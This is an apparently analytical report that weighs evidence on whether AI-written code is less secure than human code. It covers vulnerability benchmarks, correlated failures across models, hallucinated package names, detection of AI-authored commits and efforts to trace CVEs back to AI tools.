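The mix of tasks is probably the main reason the average score has stayed flat. Models passed 83% of the SQL injection tasks and 87% of the cryptography tasks, but only 15% of the cross-site scripting tasks and 12% of the log injection tasks. The last two rates have barely changed since 2025, when they were 14% and 12%, according to Help Net Security's *AI can write your code*. Each weakness class accounts for a quarter of the score, so a model that made no mistakes on SQL injection and cryptography but was average on the other two would score only 57%. The average can therefore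 hardly rise unless models improve on cross-site scripting and log injection.

Log injection is also one of the blind spots in the 32-model study, so the two studies agree on that weakness. But it is one of 31 weakness classes in CWEval and one of four in Veracode's tests. If models improved on many other weaknesses, the CWEval score would rise and Veracode's would barely change.

The choice of models also matters. Only two of the eleven newest models in Veracode's report, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash, are among the 32. Santos de Moura and colleagues compared each model with its own predecessors, whereas Veracode compares group averages. The 56% is the mean of those eleven models, which range from 50% for Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max to 68% for GPT-5.5. The announcement presents it as the average of more than 100 models tested since the program began, but that can't be right because the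 report gives averages of 52% for general-purpose models and 51% for coding models. The newest models are therefore a few points better than the full set.

Veracode's results for OpenAI's models resemble those of the 32-model study, with no sign of further progress after GPT-5. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) reported pass rates of 70% to 72% for GPT-5 models that reason at length before answering, when the average was 55%. GPT-5.5 then scored 68%. With 80 tasks, a drop from 72% to 68% is about three tasks, so it may mean nothing. GPT-5.5's score also shows that models can do better on the two hardest weaknesses, cross-site scripting and log injection. Even if it passed every other task, it must have passed at least 36% of the tasks on these two, well over twice the average.

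Static and dynamic testing could also give different results. In the paper on SecurityEval, an early benchmark, a static tool found the targeted weakness in 18% of Copilot's answers, while manual inspection found it in 74%. Static tools also raise false alarms. Veracode says it chose weaknesses its tool detects very accurately, so it didn't review the results by hand. If the tool's error rate stays the same from year to year, its errors shift the pass rate up or down but don't hide a rising trend. They could hide one only if newer models increasingly wrote safe code that the tool failed to recognize.

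That possibility matters most for cross-site scripting, the only weakness on which the studies' results clearly conflict. On CWEval, the share of working answers with this flaw fell to zero for OpenAI's flagship and dropped sharply for Google, DeepSeek and MiniMax, but remained at 100% for Qwen's models. Veracode found only a small recent improvement. It argues that the code available to a model completing one function often doesn't show whether a variable holds text from a visitor and therefore needs cleaning. If Veracode's tasks leave this less clear than CWEval's do, both results could be right. Running Veracode's tool on the 380,800 CWEval programs would show how much of the difference comes from the testing method.

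Veracode also checks only that the code compiles, not that it works. The company checked a small subset by hand and found that secure but useless answers were extremely rare, so this probably explains little.

Cannavale and colleagues found more improvement than their summary suggests. They call the gains by GPT and Claude models marginal, with the gap shrinking by about five percentage points. Their detailed results show a change of roughly that size at the first upgrade, but by the newest versions, the gap at $k=10$ had shrunk by 21.6 points for GPT and 12.9 for Claude. Only Meta's Llama models showed no significant change.

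The evidence therefore suggests that models have become better at avoiding many weaknesses, though some developers have made much more progress than others. A few weaknesses still appear about as often as before.

### Is AI-written code worse than human-written code?

A high rate of insecure code from AI would be much stronger evidence for the proposed feedback loop if people wrote insecure code less often on the same tasks. User studies have tried to measure this by giving an AI assistant to only some of the programmers, and the two best-known studies disagree.

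Perry and colleagues found that participants with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one and were also more likely to believe their code was secure. In *Lost at C* (2023), Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students write a shopping list program in C. Students with an assistant made critical security errors at a rate no more than 10% higher than those without one.

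The tasks may explain the difference. Perry and colleagues set tasks that obviously involved security, such as encrypting a message, where one unsuitable method makes the whole answer insecure. In Sandoval and colleagues' shopping-list task, the danger came from small memory-handling mistakes, which students often make without help. Both studies are also dated. Sandoval and colleagues tested an early assistant that suggested code as a person typed, and Perry and colleagues tested one that answered written requests in a separate panel, from which participants could copy code. Both studies provide little evidence about someone who asks an agent for a whole program and never reads it. Of the two results, the overconfidence that Perry and colleagues saw may apply best in that case, because people who believe their code is secure have less reason to check it.

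Asare and colleagues compared Copilot with human developers by collecting cases in which developers had introduced a vulnerability in C or C++ and later fixed it, then giving Copilot the code leading up to the mistake. Copilot reproduced the vulnerable version more often than the fixed one, but it made the mistake less consistently than the developers had. The developers had made it in every case because the study included only cases where they did.

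SusVibes allows the same kind of comparison with more recent models, though it wasn't designed to. Its 186 tasks include only features for which the developers' first version worked but failed the security tests. Those developers would therefore score 100% for function and 0% for security, while about a fifth of the working features that Claude 4 Sonnet wrote in SWE-agent were secure.

The agent's score does not show that it is safer than a typical developer. Suppose developers write 10,000 features and make a security mistake in 2% of them. If researchers build a benchmark from those 200 mistakes, those developers score zero on it. If the mistakes were pure chance, other developers of the same skill would get 98% of the 200 features right, far more than an agent that gets 20% right. In practice, other developers would do worse than 98%, because some features are harder to write safely. Finding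 out how much worse would require new programmers to do the tasks.

Veracode's 56% has the same problem, because there is no score for professional developers completing the same 80 functions with no mention of security. Handing the work to AI would make software less secure if developers passed 80% of the functions, but more secure if they passed 40%. People might well do badly on log injection and cross-site scripting, since Veracode notes that even humans find it difficult to trace data through a program consistently.

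These rates also don't measure how much of all AI-written code is vulnerable. Every task in Veracode's tests offers a chance to make a particular mistake, and much ordinary code doesn't. The results therefore don't support the claim in Veracode's spring update that "nearly half of all AI-generated code contains known security vulnerabilities" when nobody gives the model security guidance. If one function in 20 offered such a chance, and models made the mistake 44% of the time, about 2% of functions would have one of these flaws. A program with a few hundred functions could still have several.

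A rate without a human baseline is still useful for comparing models, versions and languages, as long as the tasks stay the same. It can also reveal flaws worth fixing no matter who writes them. CWEval would suit a direct comparison with people, because its tasks are short and its tests don't depend on who wrote the answer. Professional programmers could complete the same functions from the same comments, and researchers could run the same two sets of tests on their code. To reflect current practice, some programmers should work alone, some should review an assistant's answers, and some should accept whatever the assistant writes.

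## Experiments on whether AI-written programs share the same flaws

In the 32-model study, almost every model failed to remove line breaks from text that a visitor had typed, but all the models were completing the same short function from the same prompt. The claim that AI-written programs have correlated flaws is broader, because it covers programs written for different people and purposes and compares them with human-written ones. Most experiments so far include only AI-written programs.

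### Predicting flaws from what a visitor can see

Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) looked for *recurrence*, the reappearance of the same weakness when a model does the same or a similar task. They asked whether the functions a visitor can see in a web application, such as logging in or uploading a file, predict flaws in the hidden code. If each program's flaws were random, knowing its functions would help very little in predicting them.

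Kordonsky and colleagues had six models write 1,050 applications, most of them web applications of five types, including online shops, blogs and dashboards. They used two static analysis tools, CodeQL and Semgrep, to list the flaws in each program. For each model, they summarized the flaws in some of its programs as a profile, then used the profile to predict the flaws in programs they had held back.

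At least one prediction was correct for 69.4% of the held-out programs when checked against CodeQL's findings, and for 72.5% when checked against Semgrep's. With the same number of random guesses per program, the figures were 10.1% and 20.3%.

The predictions also worked on new types of application. The table gives the share of programs with at least one correct prediction, based on Semgrep's findings. For the second column of percentages, the profile came entirely from other types of application. The last column is a score for how consistently the same flaws recurred when the researchers reworded a request for the same application.

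| Model | Same application types | Type left out of the profile | Persistence under rewording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 88% | 86% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 85% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84% | 81% | 25% |
| Composer | 82% | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 70% | 30% |
| Grok | 73% | 74% | 12% |

(The success rates here are averages over application types, which may be why they are mostly higher than the overall 72.5%.)

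Leaving out an application type hardly changed the results. The scores for rewording are much lower, so the flaws in any one program seem to depend a good deal on wording or chance. Each model apparently repeats a small enough set of flaws that guessing them is worthwhile, even though it doesn't write the same program every time.

However, random guesses are easy to beat because they treat every flaw as equally likely. A fixed list of the most common flaws might do much better without any knowledge of the program. Kordonsky and colleagues partly addressed this by removing the three most common flaws from the Semgrep results. The profiles still made a correct prediction for 63.6% of the programs with rarer flaws, compared with 18.3% for random guesses. But some of the remaining flaws are also more common than others, so a comparison with a fixed list would still be useful.

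One correct prediction counts as a success, however many others are wrong. For five of the six models, on average no more than 36% of the predicted kinds of flaw were in the program. The standard is less lenient than it sounds for three models, because whenever the predictions caught one of the flaws that CodeQL had found in a program, they caught all of them, probably because most of these programs had only one kind.

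The experiment checked the profile's predictions against scanner findings, some of which were false alarms. When Kordonsky and colleagues checked a sample by hand, 82% of CodeQL's findings and 74% of Semgrep's were genuine insecure patterns. A false alarm can recur as reliably as a real flaw, because a scanner that flags a harmless coding habit will flag it every time, and the profile's prediction of it then counts as correct. The experiment also does not establish that an attacker could exploit the genuine patterns.

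In the most informative test of correlation, Kordonsky and colleagues predicted flaws using the wrong model's profile. The share of each program's flaws that the predictions covered fell by 16.4 percentage points on average, so the models do have habits of their own. Grok's were the most distinctive, with a success rate 25.7 points lower under another model's profile. But the predictions kept about three-quarters of their coverage with the wrong profile, which suggests that much of the pattern is common to all six models.

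The pattern may also appear in code written by people. Kordonsky and colleagues note that security testers already guess at likely flaws from the visible functions of ordinary websites. Running the same test on human-written applications of the same five types would show how much of the pattern is due to AI.

### Nine scripts from three assistants

In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) gave ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini the same three requests, which an office worker might make: collect product prices from a website, send a batch of emails from a template, and sort new files into folders. Another AI tool, Claude Code, reviewed the nine scripts and merged its findings into 17 classes of flaw. Nine of the 17 appeared in code from all three assistants, and 14 appeared in code from at least two.

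Each assistant wrote each script only once, so the experiment can't separate an assistant's habits from chance. Kahn and Hastings told the reviewer, Claude Code, to list at most five flaws per script, and it listed exactly five for all nine, 45 in total. The assistants' similar totals of 12 to 14 classes each therefore partly reflect this limit. The limit may also have hidden some overlap, if a flaw ranked in the top five for one script but just outside it for another. But a single AI reviewer that tends to notice the same things in every script could have exaggerated the overlap. A few of the 17 classes, such as unused code, would rarely help an attacker.

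Kahn and Hastings conclude that the risk comes from the task, whichever assistant does it. Their data fit this conclusion, but it also gives reason to doubt that the overlap has much to do with AI. Only a script that sends email can mishandle email addresses, so any three programmers, human or AI, would probably share some flaws if given that task. The comparison would have been much more useful if it had included scripts from three human programmers, reviewed in the same way.

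### Programs that fail on the same input

Engineers studied shared mistakes long before AI wrote code, because a technique called N-version programming depends on avoiding them. Several teams write the same program independently, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If the teams' mistakes are independent, two versions out of three will rarely be wrong on the same input.

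In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor, then ran the programs on a million random inputs. Several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent. Most of these joint failures came from a few kinds of mistake, notably in difficult geometric calculations.

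Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI in place of the students. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language (Pascal, Python or Rust). Forty-eight of the programs passed an entry test of 200 random cases, modeled on the original test, and were then run on a million random inputs. Twenty-seven of the 48 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, while about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

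Nearly all of the joint failures seem to come from one mistake. The published totals fit exactly if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs and two others shared the remaining ten. A group of three programs that decides by majority will then be wrong on some input if at least two of its members belong to the 18, or if it contains the other pair. The number of such groups is

$$\binom{18}{2}\times 30+\binom{18}{3}+46=5{,}452$$

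There are 17,296 possible groups of three, which leaves 11,844 that never fail. That is the number Ron and colleagues counted.

The shared mistake was probably the one the researchers found most often when they read the code. Part of the task is to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The answer depends on the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in code from several agents. More than a third of the programs had the same fault, and most of the others had none that the tests could find, so the correlation is very uneven.

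Voting corrected isolated mistakes far better than the shared one. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a group of three failed on 131. But one especially faulty program accounts for 218 of the 387, and any two sound programs can outvote it. On the 419 inputs that triggered the shared mistake, the chance of failing fell only from 37.5% for a single program to 31% for a group of three. A developer who asks several assistants for the same program and compares the answers might have the same problem.

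The students had difficulty with the geometry too, so this experiment does not establish that AI-written programs are more alike than human-written ones. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) comes closer to the needed comparison because it covers older human-written programs, AI-written programs and pairs with one of each. Combining AI-written programs improved reliability, but the gain depended strongly on the specification, the language and how the researchers generated the code. If the results vary that much, an experiment with one specification about radar readings can't show whether AI or people share more mistakes.

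Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 problems from programming contests instead. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages, and the researchers compared which tests the faulty solutions failed. If one program fails $F_i$ of $T$ tests and another fails $F_j$, and their failures are independent, the number of tests that both fail will average

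$$E=\frac{F_iF_j}{T}$$

For example, if one program fails two of ten tests and another fails three, the expected overlap is 0.6 tests. The actual overlap was significantly larger than expected for 65.9% of pairs, and for 71.8% on extreme inputs, such as the largest that a problem allows.

The formula assumes that all tests are equally hard, and Jo and colleagues showed how much that kind of assumption can exaggerate correlation. Nogueira and colleagues analyzed the extreme inputs separately to limit the problem, but some tests within each group are surely harder than others.

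Their comparison between models is more reliable, because the difficulty of the tests affects every pair of programs. Voting among three programs from the same model achieved 27% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Voting among programs from at least two models achieved 44%. So some failures are particular to each model, and mixing models helps, though it still achieves less than half of the possible improvement. Rewording the prompt made very little difference, even when the researchers asked for unconventional solutions.

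Counting failed tests can also miss mistakes that programs share. When Nogueira and colleagues read roughly 650 of the faulty programs, they often found one cause behind many different patterns of failure. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different ways, but most contained the same error. They used a grid's overall dimensions and totals to calculate an answer that depended on its layout.

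All of these experiments measured wrong answers rather than vulnerabilities. The shop's unsafe search form would pass most contest-style tests, so the comparison would leave it out. If models share logic errors, they plausibly share security flaws too, but the rates could be quite different.

### Similar code and similar mistakes

AI-written programs might share flaws because their code is alike. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) compared correct solutions by GPT-4 with human solutions to the same problems and found that GPT-4 used a narrower range of algorithms. They warned that this could lead to the same vulnerabilities appearing at many companies, but they didn't measure vulnerabilities. They also found that the models tended to produce correct and efficient solutions. If models consistently use a safe method, such as sending a visitor's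 text to the database separately from the query, the similarity would reduce flaws.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) examines programs that people submitted to Kaggle, a site that runs machine-learning competitions. AI made the programs more alike in how they were written, but not necessarily in what they did, so similar code is weak evidence of similar flaws.

It is also unclear whether better models will make the problem smaller. In the contest problems, the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reported what looks like the opposite for multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate, even if different companies had made them. Models from the same company also agreed more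 often than others. On a set of 14,042 questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On another set, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Both results could be right, because they measure different things. Nogueira and colleagues examined whether two programs fail on the same tests. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and checked whether the wrong answers matched. Strong models could fail mostly on different tasks and still make the same mistake on the few tasks where both fail.

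If the same were true of security, though this is only a guess, better models would produce two vulnerable programs less often, but when they did, the two would more often share a vulnerability. Some of the agreement on multiple-choice questions probably comes from the questions themselves, since both people and models choose some wrong answers more often than others. Both groups of researchers also used models well behind the current best.

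### Package names that do not exist

References to nonexistent packages are one kind of shared flaw that is much easier to count. *Packages* are pieces of reusable code that programmers publish in public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Most programs rely on them, and coding assistants sometimes refer to ones that don't exist. Almost anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker could publish malicious code under an invented one, and people who follow the assistant's suggestion would install it. Security researchers call this *slopsquatting*.

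Invented package names also make it easier to tell when two programs share a flaw. If both call for the same missing package, a single malicious package under that name could affect both.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) examined 576,000 code samples from 16 models, none newer than 2024. Of the packages the models recommended, 19.7% did not exist. The rate averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones.

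To test whether these invented names were random errors, the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced one and ran each prompt ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. A large share of the invented names therefore seemed to be consistent errors that rerunning the prompt would not fix, while almost as many seemed to be random.

Spracklen and colleagues counted 205,474 distinct invented names, and 81% of them appeared in the output of only one model. This suggests that invented names recur often within a model but rarely across models. However, the count gives a name that appeared once as much weight as one that appeared hundreds of times.

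Newer models still invent packages. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package references were to packages that did not exist. The lowest rate among 2024 models was also 3.6%, so the best rate had not improved. Open-weight models showed the clearest improvement, since DeepSeek V3.2 did about as well as the commercial models.

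All five models invented 104 of the same names. That is less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct names in the study, but those 104 names made up 42% of all the references to invented packages. Counting references instead of names makes the overlap between models look much more serious. (These figures replace those in earlier versions of the paper, which gave 127 shared names and rates of up to 6.1%. Churilov had mistakenly counted some correct references to real packages.)

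The models' training data may explain part of the overlap. Tutorials often refer to a package by an informal name, and models from different companies could all have learned it from the same pages. More than half of the 104 names differ from a real package's name by only one character. People make such mistakes too, and attackers were registering misspelled package names well before AI wrote code. All five models answered identical prompts, which probably made their answers more alike than those that real users get.

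*WildCode Revisited* (2025), by contrast, found no sign that models invent the same package names. It put real users' ChatGPT requests to five newer models, which invented 21 JavaScript packages, and each name appeared only once. But the sample was small. In Churilov's much larger sample, only 16 of the 104 shared names were for JavaScript, and those 16 accounted for 209 references in nearly 200,000 answers, so a few hundred answers could easily contain none of them twice.

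How often models invent package names depends on the model and on what it can look up. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that eight models, some very small, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended. Giving them retrieved reference material cut this to 11.5%. The security company TrendAI reports in *Slopsquatting When AI Agents Hallucinate Malicious Packages* that coding agents with live web search invented about half as many names as models without it. Churilov's models had neither retrieved material nor web search, and one of them, GPT-5.4-mini, ran with minimal reasoning, so the rate for today's best agents is probably lower than 3.6% to 5.0%.

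Attackers seem to have made little use of the invented names so far. In about six months, people registered 25 of the 2,282 names, or roughly 1%. At least one of these packages contained malware, but others may have come from researchers or from people protecting the name. Churilov's list of 104 shared names was public by mistake for most of that time, which provided a test of whether publicity attracts attackers. People registered just one of the 104, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect, since it could reliably have detected only a rise from 1% to about 10%. However, at least 23 other package names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries removed.

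A registry can also protect every program that requests a shared name by blocking that name once. When Churilov reported the original list to PyPI in April 2026, PyPI's existing rules already prevented outsiders from registering most of the Python names on it, but 41 were still available.

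## What public code and vulnerability records show

Public code, unlike code generated for an experiment, rarely comes with a record of whether AI wrote it. Researchers have to infer this, and their results depend heavily on the method they use.

### Working out which code AI wrote

The simplest evidence that AI helped write code is a signature on the *commit*, a saved change to a project. A coding agent may commit from its own account or add a line naming itself as co-author. But developers can turn off many of these signatures, and some tools never leave one.

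Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, looked for several kinds of trace in more than 180 million repositories. They found 850,157 commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in data up to late 2025. Searching only for Claude's own account would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. They also compared their commit counts with another group's count of pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025:

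| Agent | Pull requests | Commits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Codex mostly works through pull requests, and projects often merge these in a way that removes the agent's name from the commits. A researcher who looked only at commits would therefore count almost all of Codex's work as human-written.

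A detector that reliably recognized unsigned AI-written code would solve this problem, but nobody has built one. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the signatures from commits in 1,226 projects and tested whether detectors could still tell which came from agents. The best detector rated a random agent commit as more likely to be an agent's than a random human commit 86% of the time. But agents had signed only about 6% of the commits, so only a third of those it flagged had carried an agent's signature. Some of the others may have been unsigned AI work, but nobody can check.

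The detectors also relied mostly on the message describing each commit, which was typically 73 words long for Claude Code and 10 for people. Horikawa and colleagues gave a detector only the changed code and compared Claude Code's commits with human commits of similar size from the same project and month. The detector ranked them correctly 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Telling one agent from another is easier. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) describes a classifier that identified which of five agents had opened a pull request, scoring 97.2% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. But every pull request it classified was already known to come from an agent.

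Older human code is a poor substitute for recent human code, partly because it uses older libraries. Horikawa and colleagues also found that commits without an AI signature now have longer messages and more changed lines per file than in 2020 and 2021. People's habits may have changed, or some of the newer commits may contain unlabeled AI-written code.

### A detector that found AI nearly everywhere in 2022

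The broadest claims about AI-written vulnerabilities in public code depend on a detector of this kind. In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected changes to the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects from January 2022 to mid-2025, and more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs, pairing vulnerable code with its repaired version. Their detector combined five existing tools for recognizing AI-written text and labeled each piece of code as human or AI from the code alone, without using signatures.

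By these labels, people introduced more than 75% of the vulnerabilities. AI's share was much higher in a few weakness classes, reaching 50.7% for CWE-1236 (spreadsheet files whose contents can run as formulas) and 43.1% for CWE-916 (weak protection of stored passwords). The paper's names for both classes differ from those in the CWE catalogue. AI-labeled and human-labeled vulnerabilities were about equally severe, with median scores of 7.0 and 7.1 out of 10. Attackers could reach 86.8% of the AI-labeled vulnerabilities over a network, compared with 80.8% of the human-labeled ones.

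The detector is too inaccurate to support most of this. Wang and colleagues tested it on equal numbers of human and AI files, and it was right 72% of the time. It recognized 72% of the AI files, and its published precision implies that it also labeled about 29% of the human files as AI. If the true share of AI code is $s$, the share that the detector reports should be about

$$0.72\,s+0.29\,(1-s)$$

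At the error rate measured in its test, the detector would attribute 29% of the vulnerabilities to AI even if AI had written none of the code. It attributed less than 25%. So either its error rate on this code was different, or AI wrote almost none of these vulnerabilities, and we can't use that figure to determine how many AI introduced.

The results for 2022 are even harder to believe. The detector attributed 60% to 68% of contributions to AI throughout that year, which the formula would convert to a true share of roughly 70% to 90%. The most popular open-source projects can't have been mostly AI-written in 2022, because OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of that November, and Google put AI's share of its own new code at 25% two years later.

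A likely explanation is the age of the human files in the test, which all date from 2008 to 2010. Wang and colleagues chose those years to be certain that no language model had written the code. But programming languages, libraries and habits have changed a great deal since then, so the detector could do fairly well on the test by labelling all modern code as AI-written.

The two halves of the test set also contain different mixes of software. Web and application code made up 56% of the AI files and 26% of the human ones. If the detector tends to label web code as AI-written, the code it labels that way would have more network-reachable flaws regardless of who wrote it. This could also explain the higher AI shares in certain weakness classes.

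Random labeling errors have the opposite effect, because they make two groups look more alike. Suppose that AI wrote half of all files, and that 20% of AI files and 10% of human files contain a flaw. With this detector's error rates, about 17% of the files labeled AI and 13% of those labeled human would contain a flaw, so the ten-point gap would shrink to about four points. The finding that vulnerabilities in AI-written code are no more severe than those in human-written code could therefore be true, or labeling errors could have masked a difference.

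Wang and colleagues also report conflicting results on whether AI repairs more vulnerabilities than it introduces. In one analysis, AI's share of introductions exceeds its share of repairs in every language, by 0.4 percentage points in Rust and 7.6 in C#. In another, AI's share of repairs is three to five points higher than its share of introductions throughout 2022 and remains higher for most of 2023. They don't reconcile the two results, and differences this small mean little when the detector mislabels more than a quarter of the files.

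Wang and colleagues also claim in the abstract that "near-identical insecure templates recur across unrelated projects". This claim matters more for the proposed loop, because it would be direct evidence of correlated vulnerabilities in deployed software. It may be true, but the paper provides no evidence for it. They counted weakness classes and didn't compare the vulnerable code in different projects, and two programs can have flaws in the same class with almost no code in common.

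### Flaws in code that carries an AI label

Researchers can avoid using AI-code detectors by starting with code that is labeled as AI-written. They miss unlabeled AI code this way, but they can be more confident that AI wrote the code they study.

For *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) searched GitHub in February 2024 for comments such as "by ChatGPT" or "using GitHub Copilot", and counted the code from the comment onward as AI-written. After removing duplicates, text files and files in languages that the static analysis tool CodeQL couldn't read, they had 7,703 files, most attributed to ChatGPT. CodeQL found no identifiable weakness in 87.9% of them. The rest, about 930 files, contained 4,241 findings, or four to five each on average. Python files had findings most often, at 16% to 19% depending on the assistant, compared with about 9% for JavaScript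 and 2.5% to 7% for TypeScript.

The 87.9% figure for files with no findings is a useful correction to laboratory results, in which models often fail around half of the tasks that researchers chose to draw out mistakes. But a file with no findings isn't necessarily secure, and many files are too short or simple to contain a serious flaw. The comments crediting an assistant also date from when people mostly pasted pieces of ChatGPT's code into their own programs, and developers who write such comments may be more careful than those who don't.

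*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) found a very different result for vibe coding. The researchers looked for repositories with traces of Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds websites from a description. They kept only those where the first commit and at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code were credited to AI. That left 9,041 applications, almost all for the web. About 11% of the web applications were running on the public internet, and the researchers picked 200 of these at random.

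AI agents audited each application four times, using two tools and two sets of instructions, and produced 11,150 reports. Merging the duplicates left 2,125 possible vulnerabilities. Another agent then tested whether each one could be exploited on the live site, and two researchers reviewed the 1,287 that remained and accepted 1,186. Of the 200 applications, 91% had at least one vulnerability, and those had a median of six. The researchers rated about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities as high or critical severity.

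Broken access control was the most common problem, affecting 64% of the applications, as in the shop that lets any customer open another customer's order. Static analyzers tend to miss such flaws, so part of the gap between 12% of files and 91% of applications probably comes from the difference in method. Deng and colleagues examined whole applications and their behavior, while Schreiber and Tippe scanned single files for known patterns.

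More than half of the vulnerabilities came from breaking security rules that the user had probably never mentioned, such as checking permissions on the server. Others came from unfinished work. In one application, the login code contained a note to add a password check later, but nobody added it before the application went online, so anyone could log in by entering a registered email address.

Deng and colleagues checked their results more carefully than most. Two outside researchers audited 20 applications without seeing the reports and found nothing that the agents had missed. This reduces the concern that Claude Code, which was one of the auditing agents and also wrote many of the applications, would miss its own mistakes. But 20 applications is a small sample, and the check would not catch flaws that both people and AI tend to overlook.

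The study has no comparison group of human-written applications. Deng and colleagues cite figures from OWASP, an organization that ranks web application risks, which found broken access control in 3.74% of applications. They warn against a direct comparison because OWASP used different software and methods. Four AI audits followed by human review might also find several vulnerabilities in most small websites that people built in a hurry. The 91% figure shows that the typical vibe-coded application in this sample is insecure, but we can't tell from it whether a person would have written a more secure one.

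*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, does include human-written code. The static analysis tool Semgrep checked which warnings each commit added to a project:

| How the commit was made | New warnings per 1,000 lines |
| --- | --- |
| Vibe coding | 0.47 |
| Person and AI together | 0.15 |
| Person alone | 0.12 |

Vibe-coded commits added almost four times as many warnings per line as commits people wrote alone, while commits people wrote with AI added only slightly more than those written alone. This fits the idea that people catch many of AI's mistakes when they are involved. But if people vibe-code mostly new websites and write other kinds of software more carefully, the type of project could explain some of the difference. A fair test would compare commits that do similar work in similar projects.

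Khosravani and Mockus looked at commits in which people fixed bugs and checked who had made the previous change to the same file. Claude Code had made it a third as often as its share of the project's commits would predict. The ratio was 0.38 for the agent OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider. The researchers take these results as evidence against the idea that AI systematically introduces more defects than people do.

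That seems too strong to me as a reading of bugs in general, and it says even less about vulnerabilities.

The count covers only fixes made by people. A developer who asks Claude Code to repair its own bugs would lower the ratio even if the code it writes is no better. This is probably common, since 55% of Claude Code's commits mention fixing bugs. Most of these bugs are also unrelated to security, and a vulnerability can go unnoticed for years because the program still works.

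### Tracing CVEs back to AI, and CVEs for flaws that don't exist

The Vibe Security Radar, a project by researchers at Georgia Tech, looks for known vulnerabilities that AI-written code helped cause. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, the researchers collect public security advisories, find the commit that fixed each vulnerability, and trace the fixed code back to the commit that introduced it. If that commit has an AI tool's signature, AI agents examine the software project's history to decide whether the AI-written code contributed to the vulnerability.

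By March 2026 the project had confirmed 74 cases. The researchers had scanned more than 43,000 advisories, according to Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, so the confirmed cases made up less than 0.2%. The latest count on Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* dashboard is 78 cases among 46,831 advisories, with coverage up to March 24, 2026.

These percentages are weak evidence of how much AI contributes to vulnerabilities. Only 24% of the advisories on the dashboard came with a fix, and the method can't trace a vulnerability without one. The 78 cases are about 0.7% of the roughly 11,200 it could trace, and many of the others probably concern code that people wrote before coding agents existed. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, said in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the 74 cases are a lower bound and not a ratio. AI may have written some of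 the code in which the researchers found no sign of it.

The method is also more likely to catch code from tools that sign their work. Claude Code appears most often in the confirmed cases, which Zhao attributes mostly to the signature it leaves, while Copilot's suggestions inside an editor leave no trace. A ranking of assistants by number of CVEs would therefore be biased against tools that sign their work.

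Zhao estimates that the true number is five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700 cases. The estimate draws on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant with more than 300 security advisories. Its developers seem to have relied heavily on vibe coding, but they removed most of the AI signatures, so the researchers could confirm only about 20 cases. If AI wrote the code behind all 300, the true number there would be 15 times the confirmed one. Other projects may remove signatures less often, so the estimate is an informed guess. It also leaves out vulnerabilities that never get a public record.

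Some vulnerability records describe flaws that don't exist. In July 2026 a new GitHub account published 55 vulnerability reports within days. The security company JFrog investigated and found that 54 were invented, according to The Next Web. They concerned the widely used database SQLite, the image library libraw and a library for playing audio on small devices. Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, reported for JFrog that the SQLite reports cited code that was missing from the affected versions or unrelated to the supposed flaw, and that their demonstrations didn't work.

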